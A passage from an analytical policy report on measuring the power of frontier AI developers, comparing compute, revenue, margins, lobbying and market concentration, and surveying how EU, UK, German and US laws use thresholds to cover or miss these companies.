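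The first three stages fit both companies well. Capability followed compute by one to three years, and substantial revenue followed about a year after that. An overseer tracking compute would therefore have roughly two to four years of warning before substantial revenue. Profit comes so late that the companies have barely begun to make any.

Lobbying doesn't fit the order, since both companies started lobbying in 2023, when Anthropic had hardly any revenue. The amounts were small, and lobbying still follows revenue if only spending in the millions of dollars counts. But in one case from railway history, companies plainly had political influence before they had any traffic. The historian Richard White told the journalist Derek Thompson that the Pacific Railway Acts of 1862 and 1864 gave two companies land and bonds for a line that experienced railway managers thought could never pay for itself.

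Later steps in the sequence can also feed earlier ones, as when Anthropic's rising sales led it to secure more compute. Compute does not always lead to capability. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, yet Goldstein and Salib list it among the developers about six months behind the leaders. Google and Meta did not follow most of the sequence, since they had profits and lobbyists long before they built chatbots.

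As one scenario among many, Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies compete hard and take in enormous revenue on very thin margins, yet are immensely powerful. If they are right about the margins, high profits would never give a warning of that power. They oppose regulating the industry's prices now.

### When falling prices accompany rising power

A crash could make the measures move in different directions, whereas the discussion above assumes that they rise together, only at different times. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those in railway history could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

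According to Fortune (2026), American railway construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of national output, and the industry went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Kshirsagar writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that the industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the mileage. The banker J.P. Morgan's syndicate gained much of its position by reorganising bankrupt lines. Standard Oil grew in the same slump. According to American Heritage's *1870s Standard Oil*, Rockefeller had a third of the country's refining after he won control of refining in Cleveland, and he was unusually confident during the panic. His share then almost tripled in a few years.

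Suppose five developers have a combined market value of $10 trillion, and their shares of both that value and the industry's customers are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, is 2,250. A crash then halves the value of every developer, and the largest buys the two smallest. It now has 55 percent of the customers and the HHI is 4,050, but its market value has fallen from $3 trillion to $2.75 trillion. A trigger set at a market value of $3 trillion would switch off even though the company now had most of the customers.

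Kshirsagar thinks an AI bust would leave newcomers worse off than the railway and telecom busts did. Railway track lasted for decades and telecom cables from the 1990s are still in use, so farmers and internet start-ups gained from cheap capacity no matter who ended up owning it. He puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. After a crash, he argues, a newcomer could not build a competitive business on old chips, and only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have the cash to keep buying new ones.

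The chip part of this argument seems overstated. Rental prices for chips were rising in early 2026, which would be odd if two-year-old chips were nearly worthless, though a crash would also reduce demand for them. Open models would also survive the companies that made them, as Kshirsagar acknowledges. The railway precedent is also a loose fit, because most of the large railway combinations formed in the 1890s or later, about 20 years after the 1873 bust and after two more busts.

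It is easier to see who would buy whom in a bust. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that AI construction, which the big technology companies used to pay for out of revenue, increasingly depends on complex and opaque financing. If Anthropic could not meet its fixed payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, those three would be among its main creditors and could end up in Morgan's position. A bust might also make political influence more valuable than ever, so Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges legislators to prepare now to refuse bailouts.

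Wheeler's warning is a reason to measure a developer's value and revenue as percentages of the industry's total, and to scrutinize mergers while stock prices are falling. The warning is still a forecast. Stock prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but that alone does not mean that rivals are for sale.

### How much six cases can prove

Writers remember these six companies because the government sued them, which makes them a poor sample for testing indicators. Even if they were a random sample of dangerous companies and market share had flagged all six, that would be weak evidence of its reliability, because an indicator that catches only 61 percent of dangerous companies would still flag six out of six about 5 percent of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

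The sample is even less useful for estimating false alarms, because it leaves out companies that had a high share and never went to court. Suppose ten companies became dangerous over the past century and all ten had first passed 70 percent of some market. If 100 companies passed that mark in total, a company that passes it has a 10 percent chance of becoming dangerous, which is just enough to justify acting when a miss does nine times the harm of a false alarm. If 1,000 passed it, the chance is 1 percent. Nobody has counted how many companies have actually passed 70 percent.

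The verdicts are also an imperfect record of which companies were dangerous. The Cato Institute thinks Standard Oil should have won its case, and many people think Meta should have lost. All six cases concerned power over customers and rivals, so they cannot show whether a lead in AI is a warning sign of a seizure of political power.

A better historical test would follow every company that reached a high market share, including those nobody sued, and track its market share, profit, market value and lobbying for 20 years. It would need to judge monopoly power by something other than a lawsuit, such as whether customers left when prices rose or whether a better rival could win them over. Share prices and accounts go back far enough for listed companies, but detailed lobbying reports cover only about three decades.

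To test the measures on AI, researchers would need confidential quarterly reports on each developer's compute, prices, costs, lead in months and spending on influence. They could then check whether a rise in one developer's share of compute predicts a rise in its share of revenue a year later, and whether a rise in revenue share predicts a rise in compute share just as often. Five developers reporting for three years would give 60 observations, but there would be much less independent evidence because a chip shortage or a crash hits all five at once. Adding the Chinese developers would help more than waiting another year.

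## What existing laws use as triggers and what they have caught

Even an indicator that gives years of warning is useless to a government if nobody can prove when a company has crossed the threshold. Seven laws in Europe and America already contain triggers that reach, or nearly reach, the five frontier developers. The competition laws apply to companies that customers cannot avoid, identified mostly by financial figures and user numbers. The AI safety laws mostly use training computation to identify models that could cause mass harm.

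### Europe's gatekeepers

Legislators wrote the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) so that regulators could act without first winning a monopoly case. It covers ten kinds of "core platform service", such as search engines, app stores, social networks and cloud computing. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, sets out the test. The law presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" for a service if it meets both of these conditions:

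- Size: turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
- Reach: at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in each of the last three financial years.

A gatekeeper has six months to meet obligations such as letting users take their data elsewhere, and the European Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers and 23 services as of April. Alphabet and Meta are among them, for products such as Google Search, Android, Facebook and WhatsApp. No company was listed for a chatbot or an AI model.

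OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth more than ten times the DMA's €75 billion minimum, but chatbots are not among the ten services the law covers. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* suggests that one of those services, "virtual assistants", could include ChatGPT or Claude. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that a standalone AI company stays outside the DMA, however large it grows, unless its products fit one of the ten categories.

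Even if ChatGPT were classed as a virtual assistant, OpenAI would not yet meet the three-year condition. OpenAI reported about 11 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to October 2024, and about 120 million for the six months to September 2025. If 2025 is the first year that counts, OpenAI would meet the condition in early 2028, more than five years after it launched ChatGPT. Claude may not meet it even then, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

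The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the numerical thresholds, after a market investigation. One provision lets it designate a company that will foreseeably gain an entrenched position, though it may then impose only some of the rules. No designation so far rests on that provision. The European Commission's *DMA Review* rules out changing the criteria for now but commits the Commission to assessing whether some AI services count as virtual assistants. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, called the review a missed opportunity on cloud computing and AI.

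### The cloud decisions

On December 8, 2026 the Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, the first cloud services to come under the DMA. AWS has about 28 percent of the world market and Azure 21 percent, yet neither met the numerical test. Kirkwood relays the explanation that individual users are hard to count because cloud companies mostly sign contracts with businesses. The test, designed for consumer apps, therefore missed the EU's two largest cloud providers, and it would probably miss an AI developer that sells mostly to businesses.

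The European Commission relied on other evidence. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites nearly two decades of market leadership and technical features that make it hard for customers to switch. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), which gives the provisional findings from June, adds that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in businesses' choice of cloud.

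This route is slow. The Commission opened its investigations on November 18, 2025, and the companies have until June 2027 to comply, nearly 19 months later. If a developer's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, it would grow almost ninefold in that time.

The decisions also cover the AI developers' suppliers, not the developers. They do not cover Google's cloud, which has about 14 percent of the world market, even though Anthropic's largest minimum payment goes to Google. The two duties that Kirkwood singles out, on switching software and moving data, would not stop a cloud company from keeping scarce chips for its own models. A third investigation, into whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing, is still open.

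Because Android and Google Search were already on the list, the Commission could act on AI more quickly. In January 2026 it opened two proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to rival AI services and share search data. Its cases on Google's use of online content for AI and on Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp rest on ordinary competition law, which has no numerical trigger.

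### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online content, did catch ChatGPT with a simpler trigger. It places extra duties on any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and has no financial or time requirement. OpenAI declared 159.1 million users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), and Reddit and Roblox also met the threshold, with 57.2 million and 46.6 million.

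The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA on August 31, 2026. OpenAI must now assess the risks its search function creates, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational function (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). The DSA also applies to SpaceXAI through the social network X, which the Commission began investigating in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok.

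The Digital Services Act (DSA) covered ChatGPT quickly because its trigger depends only on the number of users, and OpenAI itself supplied that number. But the number of users is a weak indicator of power, since ChatGPT falls under the same tier of duties as Roblox, a games platform.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, whose digital markets rules took effect in January 2025, uses turnover only to decide which companies the regulator may investigate. The threshold is more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain over 12 months. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must then show that the company has a position of strategic significance and substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, looking at least five years ahead. One way to show strategic significance is that the company can substantially influence how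 other businesses behave, which is close to Dahl's definition of power.

The CMA may use the most recent 12 months for which it can make an estimate. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its 12-month total, including the preceding quarter, has probably already passed £25 billion. In its last full calendar year, it took in $4.6 billion. The CMA would find it much harder to show that Anthropic's power is entrenched, because its customers can leave at any time.

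In October 2025, nine months after opening its investigations, the CMA designated Google in search and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covers the AI summaries above Google's results but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google let publishers keep their work out of those summaries.

Section 19a of Germany's competition act sets no numerical thresholds. Since 2021, it has let the Federal Cartel Office declare that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". The office weighs the company's dominance in particular markets, financial strength, integration along the supply chain, access to data, and how far other businesses depend on it to reach customers. Once it has made this declaration, the office can forbid specific conduct, such as favouring the company's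 own products. It has designated Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Its 2024 decision on Microsoft took account of the company's AI products and partnerships.

Each German finding lasts five years, and the one on Alphabet was due to expire around the end of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI have no such finding against them. A test with no numerical threshold is hard to game, but a developer also cannot tell when it has become subject to the law.

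### Training compute and catastrophic risk

The first test in AI safety laws applies to the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations chips perform. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. All five developers have models above the threshold, as do several companies well behind them. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by mid-2025.

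The Commission can also use its judgment to designate a model below the AI Act's threshold, weighing factors that include the model's abilities and reach. The Act presumes high reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This AI safety law therefore includes a measure of market position, though only as one factor among several.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text, which combines two measures, training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

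A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The second duty partly addresses the problem of hidden models. The EU's law mainly concerns models that developers place on the market, so it may not cover a model kept for the developer's own staff.

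SB 53 very probably covers all five developers. Its affiliate clause matters for SpaceXAI because it adds SpaceX's revenue to the developer's own. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this. The state's first public summary of incident reports is due from January 1, 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge what developers have reported.

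New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The governor signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

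The swap exempts companies that spend heavily on training but sell little or nothing from some of the laws' requirements. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 with no product on sale. If such a company trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, the first version of New York's law would have covered it once it had spent $100 million. Under the present laws, it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released. It would not have to publish a safety framework or report on internal use, even though it would be using its models only internally.

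The American federal government has no trigger of this kind in force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, about 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, to report its location and computing power. No other American rule has come as close to measuring a company's compute rather than the compute used to train a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

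Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and would require developers to put their models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The gap between the two kinds of law

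The table shows how differently the two kinds of law treat the same five developers.

| Law | Trigger | Harm in view | Covered | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, plus users; or an investigation | Market power | Google and Meta, for other products | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI |
| UK digital markets regime | Turnover, then a finding of entrenched power | Market power | Google | The other four |
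| Germany, Section 19a | A finding, with no number | Market power | Google, Meta | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | Risks from online content | Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (through X) | Anthropic |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training | Systemic risk | All five | None of the five |
| California SB 53, and New York from 2027 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Catastrophic risk | Very probably all five | None of the five |

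No law aimed at market power or user numbers covers Anthropic, which has more revenue than OpenAI. The safety laws do cover it, but they address what a model might do rather than how its owner might use it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

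If three executives used an obedient model to take over a government, the model might meet none of these conditions, because humans were overseeing it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so they would not cover an official who used AI to keep himself in power by legal means. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act lists weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as the risks every covered developer must examine. Manipulation is the closest of these to political power, but it concerns what a model does to the people it talks to.

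The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does require large developers to disclose their owners, in a statement filed with the state's financial regulator every two years. A private company has to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, which will apply to OpenAI until it lists. A listed company has to name only holders of 50 percent or more. If that means half of the equity, Anthropic would have nobody to name, while Meta's lab and SpaceXAI could name a parent company and leave out Zuckerberg and Musk. Changing "own" to "control the votes of" would make the statements a useful record of who can give orders. The regulator may be able to ask for more information on its own, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that it can consider additional reporting requirements.

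### Triggers in proposals and contracts

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that duties should apply to companies rather than to individual models, and suggested spending on AI research and development as the trigger. A training-compute threshold treats each model separately, but many of the dangers, such as theft or careless internal use, depend on how the whole company operates. Newer techniques also use more compute after the main training run, so the threshold is a worse guide to a model's ability than it was.

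Spending also rises before revenue. Anthropic spent about $2.50 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and its revenue grew about twelvefold that year. At that rate, revenue takes four to five months to reach the current level of spending, so a spending threshold would have caught Anthropic that much sooner than a revenue threshold of the same amount. It would also catch a lab with no product. It would be harder to apply to Alphabet and Meta, which would have to decide how much of their research counts as AI.

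Another proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2020) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, uses profit as the trigger. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, measured as a share of world output. On the paper's illustrative scale, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

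World output is about $120 trillion, so the first threshold is $120 billion. Alphabet's operating profit of about $129 billion in 2025 would have just exceeded it, and the company would have owed 1 percent of the $9 billion excess, or $90 million. The heavier rate starts at $1.2 trillion, far more than any company earns. The clause is therefore a plan for sharing wealth after one company has won, and it gives little warning beforehand. Its advantage as a trigger is that the threshold rises with the world economy, so nobody has to keep amending it.

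OpenAI once had something similar in force. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

Microsoft and OpenAI also used a profit figure as a proxy for very capable AI. Their contract gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people across most work. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that a 2023 agreement defined this as the point when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than general capability, but the definition did not measure how capable or dangerous the systems would be, and a company that developed AGI and kept its prices low might never have met it.

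OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI test in their agreement before it was ever triggered. Under the October 2025 version, a panel of independent experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to the models until 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached it. In April 2026 the companies amended the deal again, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technological progress. The parties to a private agreement can replace a trigger that threatens to cost them money.

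Legislators are only somewhat firmer about their triggers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered, all to address opposition. New York rewrote its trigger before anyone had to comply with it.

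### Staying under a line

Companies have several ways of keeping a measured number low, and regulators have already met most of them.

In September 2024 Britain's CMA found that it had no power to review Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million and the companies' combined share of supply was too small. Germany's cartel office had concluded in 2023 that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was not subject to merger control, because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft gained influence over it in 2019. Nothing suggests that either company arranged its deal to avoid review, but both partnerships formed years before the AI developer had enough turnover for the authorities to review them.

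Hiring can also have the same effect as an acquisition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a rival developer, and licensed its models without buying the company. The CMA decided that this counted as a merger but cleared it. Regulators are also trying to review deals that fall below their thresholds. Nvidia has challenged the EU's 2024 review of its purchase of Run:ai, whose turnover was too small for an ordinary review. Bologa reports that a ruling is due in December 2026.

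A rule based on chip ownership would miss OpenAI and Anthropic because they rent computing power. SB 53 avoids this by applying to whoever trains the model, wherever the machines are.

**Subsidiaries and minority stakes.** SB 53 adds up the revenues of companies under common control, and the DMA forbids a company to split a service into pieces to avoid the thresholds. Neither rule covers a funder that lacks control. Suppose a cloud company pays all of a laboratory's bills in return for a non-voting 30 percent stake and early access to its models. The laboratory has no sales and no controlling owner, so its revenue under SB 53 is zero.

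A developer could delay revenue by keeping its best model for its own research, or report less by booking only its own share of sales made through cloud companies. SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues", so a developer near the threshold could dispute whether it has crossed it.

Meta persuaded the Commission to stop regulating Facebook Marketplace under the DMA in April 2025. Meta had restricted trading by businesses on the service, which brought it below 10,000 business users in 2024. This could mean that Meta escaped the rule or that the rule worked, since a Marketplace with fewer businesses is less of a gateway for them.

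The DMA lets a company that meets all the law's numerical thresholds argue that it is still not a gateway. The European Commission accepted that argument for Microsoft's search engine Bing, Apple's iMessage and Samsung's browser, and reached the same view of X in 2024. This process reduces false alarms but takes time.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act count the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications, but does not mention such data. A developer could therefore train a large model, use it to generate training data, and train a smaller model on that data. The smaller model's counted compute might stay below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though much of its ability came from the larger one. In practice this gap helps only a newcomer that uses another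 company's model, because the company that trained the large model is already covered.

### How quickly a fixed number ages

A threshold can miss a company that is growing quickly as well as one that is evading it. Had SB 53 been in force in 2025, it would have classed Anthropic as small for the whole year because its 2024 revenue was $386 million, even though its revenue grew twelvefold in the meantime. The original $100 million threshold would have covered Anthropic a year earlier, so for a company growing that fast, raising the threshold to $500 million delays oversight by about a year.

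Fixed compute thresholds become less accurate over time in two ways. First, they cover more and more companies that pose little danger. When the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, a threshold set at the frontier is a sixteenth of the frontier two years later, and companies far from the lead start to cross it. California's threshold is ten times as high as Europe's, so at that pace the frontier reaches it about 20 months later. Second, fixed thresholds miss models as able as those they were meant to catch, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute required halves every eight months, a model equal to one that needed 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁵ after about 27 months.

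The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by itself. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can enact them. California's process is slower, but it keeps an agency from widening its own powers.

A threshold set relative to other developers would not need amending. A law could cover any developer that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one, or the five that spend most on research. But a company would need its rivals' confidential figures to know whether the law applied to it. SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that let a developer know before training whether it is covered, and that outsiders can verify. Only a regulator that already receives every developer's figures could apply a relative threshold that meets these criteria,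 so a government would first have to require reporting, using a fixed threshold low enough to catch all the likely leaders.

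## Whether the measures agree about the same companies

A threshold set relative to the largest developer works only if regulators agree on which developer is largest. Four of the five frontier developers come first, or tie for first, on at least one measure.

### Six rankings of five companies

The table gives each developer's figure and rank on six measures. It uses operating margin instead of the markup because only Anthropic has published enough to attempt a markup estimate. The margins cover 2025 for Alphabet and Meta, the third quarter of 2026 for Anthropic and SpaceX, and the first half of 2025 for OpenAI. Revenue is for one quarter, calculated as a quarter of the 2025 total for Meta and a quarter of the annualised rate for OpenAI. Compute is what each developer used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

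| Developer (parent) | Operating margin | Quarterly revenue | Market value | Compute used | Lobbying, Q2 2026 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | 32% (2) | $127.6 billion (1) | $3.8 trillion (1) | 1.58 million (2) | $3.57 million (2) | joint 3 |
| Meta | 41% (1) | $50 billion (2) | $1.7 trillion (4) | 1.00 million (4) | $5.99 million (1) | joint 3 |
| Anthropic | −3% (4) | $17.0 billion (3) | $2.2 trillion (2) | 1.19 million (3) | $1.97 million (3) | joint 1 |
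| OpenAI | −181% (5) | $12.5 billion (4) | $1.25 trillion (5) | 1.74 million (1) | $1.2 million (4) | joint 1 |
| SpaceXAI (SpaceX) | above zero (3) | $7.6 billion, AI only (5) | $1.77 trillion (3) | 0.62 million (5) | no figure | joint 3 |

The last column uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174. A week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The other three developers' models had scored lower when Anthropic set the record, so those developers share third place.

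No two columns rank the companies in the same order. OpenAI uses the most compute but comes last on margin and market value. SpaceX is third by value although its AI business has the least revenue and compute. Meta's value is very close to SpaceX's and is based on a share price six months older, so the two could easily swap places.

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the disagreement:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

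Here d is the difference between a company's ranks on two measures and n is the number of companies. ρ ranges from 1 when the two orders are identical to −1 when they are reversed. For revenue and market value, the squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5.

All five companies have ranks for margin, revenue, market value and compute, which gives six pairs of measures to compare. Margin and revenue agree best, with a rank correlation of 0.6, but two random orderings of five companies would agree at least that well about one time in six. Margin and compute have a correlation of −0.5. The average across the six pairs is about 0.2, so there is little sign that the four measures track a single underlying quantity called power. With only five companies, though, the test could easily miss a real connection.

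Old data is not the main reason that compute and revenue conflict. Anthropic may have caught up in compute by now, since Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents in 2025, while OpenAI's grew from 384,000 to 1.74 million. But if Anthropic ranked first in compute, OpenAI second and Google third, the correlation between compute and revenue would fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

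### Google DeepMind or Alphabet?

The first row of the table gives the compute figure for Google DeepMind but the money and lobbying figures for its parent company.

If the unit is Alphabet, its compute rises from 1.58 million H100-equivalents to 3.42 million, nearly twice OpenAI's. Google's share of the five developers' compute rises from 26 to 43 percent, and the HHI for the five rises from about 2,220 to about 2,760. The share and HHI calculations count some chips twice, because Google rents part of its fleet to Anthropic.

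Revenue is harder to split, because Google's $30.7 billion of quarterly cloud revenue combines Gemini sales with ordinary business computing and what Anthropic pays to rent computing. If only AI sales counted, Meta would probably drop from second place to last, and nobody outside Alphabet could tell whether Google ranked first or third.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that it is not settled whether DeepMind should count as part of Google or Alphabet. They merge all three under Google, which then has more recorded business relationships than any other organisation in their data.

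Whether to measure DeepMind or its parent, Alphabet, depends on the harm. Alphabet is the better unit for political and market power, because its lobbyists and Android phones serve DeepMind too. Control of capable AI depends on who can reallocate chips. Alphabet's executives could move some from search or advertising to DeepMind, but they have promised others to cloud customers. A regulator would therefore want both DeepMind's current use, as a lower bound on the computing power available to it, and Alphabet's total, as an upper bound.

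### Which market?

The HHI changes even more depending on how the market is defined. *Artificial Intelligence*, Piyush Akimitsu's paper on supply-chain chokepoints, calculates it for many parts of the industry as of July 2026. The table also includes the HHI for compute used by the five developers. The last column, 10,000 divided by the HHI, is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same HHI.

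| What is counted | HHI | Equal-sized holders |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Model usage on one platform, by developer | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud services, by provider | 1,410 | 7 |
| Compute used by the five developers | about 2,220 | 4.5 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, by maker | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Leading models released in early 2026, by country | about 5,500 | 1.8 |
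| Advanced chip packaging, by company | 8,100 | 1.2 |

By US agencies' standard of 1,800, AI is either highly concentrated or nowhere near it.

Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can send requests to many companies' models. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The OpenRouter data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, and people who choose such a service are presumably more willing than most to switch between models.

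A rough index based on sales is much higher than the 1,150 measured on OpenRouter. With quarterly sales of $17.0 billion for Anthropic, $12.5 billion for OpenAI and about $3 billion for the six Chinese firms combined, the HHI is about 4,200. If Google sold as much AI as Anthropic, the HHI would be about 3,000. Including smaller sellers would lower both figures, but their sales would have to be very large to bring the index down to 1,150.

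The index by country, based on model counts, is the least reliable number in the table. It rests on 23 models released between January and July, and its value of 5,539 matches a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index by 340 points. In all of 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of roughly 4,100. An index by country is useful for thinking about rivalry between states, but it doesn't show which company is too strong.

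Chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 percent of it. Every developer depends on TSMC, so this score cannot rank the developers, but it does show that a failure at TSMC would stop them all.

A concentrated supplier can hurt a developer more by raising prices when its input makes up a larger share of the developer's costs. *Artificial Intelligence* uses a standard result: if an input makes up a fraction θ of unit cost, a 1 percent rise in its price raises that cost by θ percent. The metal gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a gallium supplier can threaten chipmakers only by cutting them off. Compute was about 56 percent of Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, so a 10 percent rise in what its cloud providers charge would raise its costs by almost 6 percent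 if it bought the same amount.

### Narrow markets and broad ones

Economists have had a similar argument about the whole American economy. Industry statistics show rising concentration, but C. Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang found in *Concentration in Product Markets* (2026) that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019 in the kind of narrow markets an antitrust court would use. When they grouped the same products into broader sectors, concentration rose. They attribute this to large firms expanding into one another's markets.

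Concentration can fall within individual markets while rising across them combined. Suppose two markets of equal size each have one large firm with 60 percent and four local firms with 10 percent each. Each market has an HHI of 4,000, and the two combined have an HHI of 2,000. Then each large firm enters the other's market. In both markets, the large firms now have 45 and 40 percent, and three local firms have 5 percent each. The HHI within each market falls to 3,700, but the combined HHI rises to 3,650.

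AI could easily follow this pattern, because one model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. Customers in each line of business might gain a supplier while the same few developers came to dominate all of them. An antitrust court would see competition improving even as those developers gained political influence. The broad figure is the better guide to that influence, which comes from a company's total size.

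In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) gives another reason not to settle on one market yet. He describes four futures for the industry, depending on whether models become interchangeable and how much money it takes to build one. Market power may become concentrated in all four, but in different parts of the supply chain. The leading developers earn the profits their valuations assume only if models stay distinct and expensive to build. Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four futures, so their market share is the safer one to track.

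### Counting relationships instead of sales

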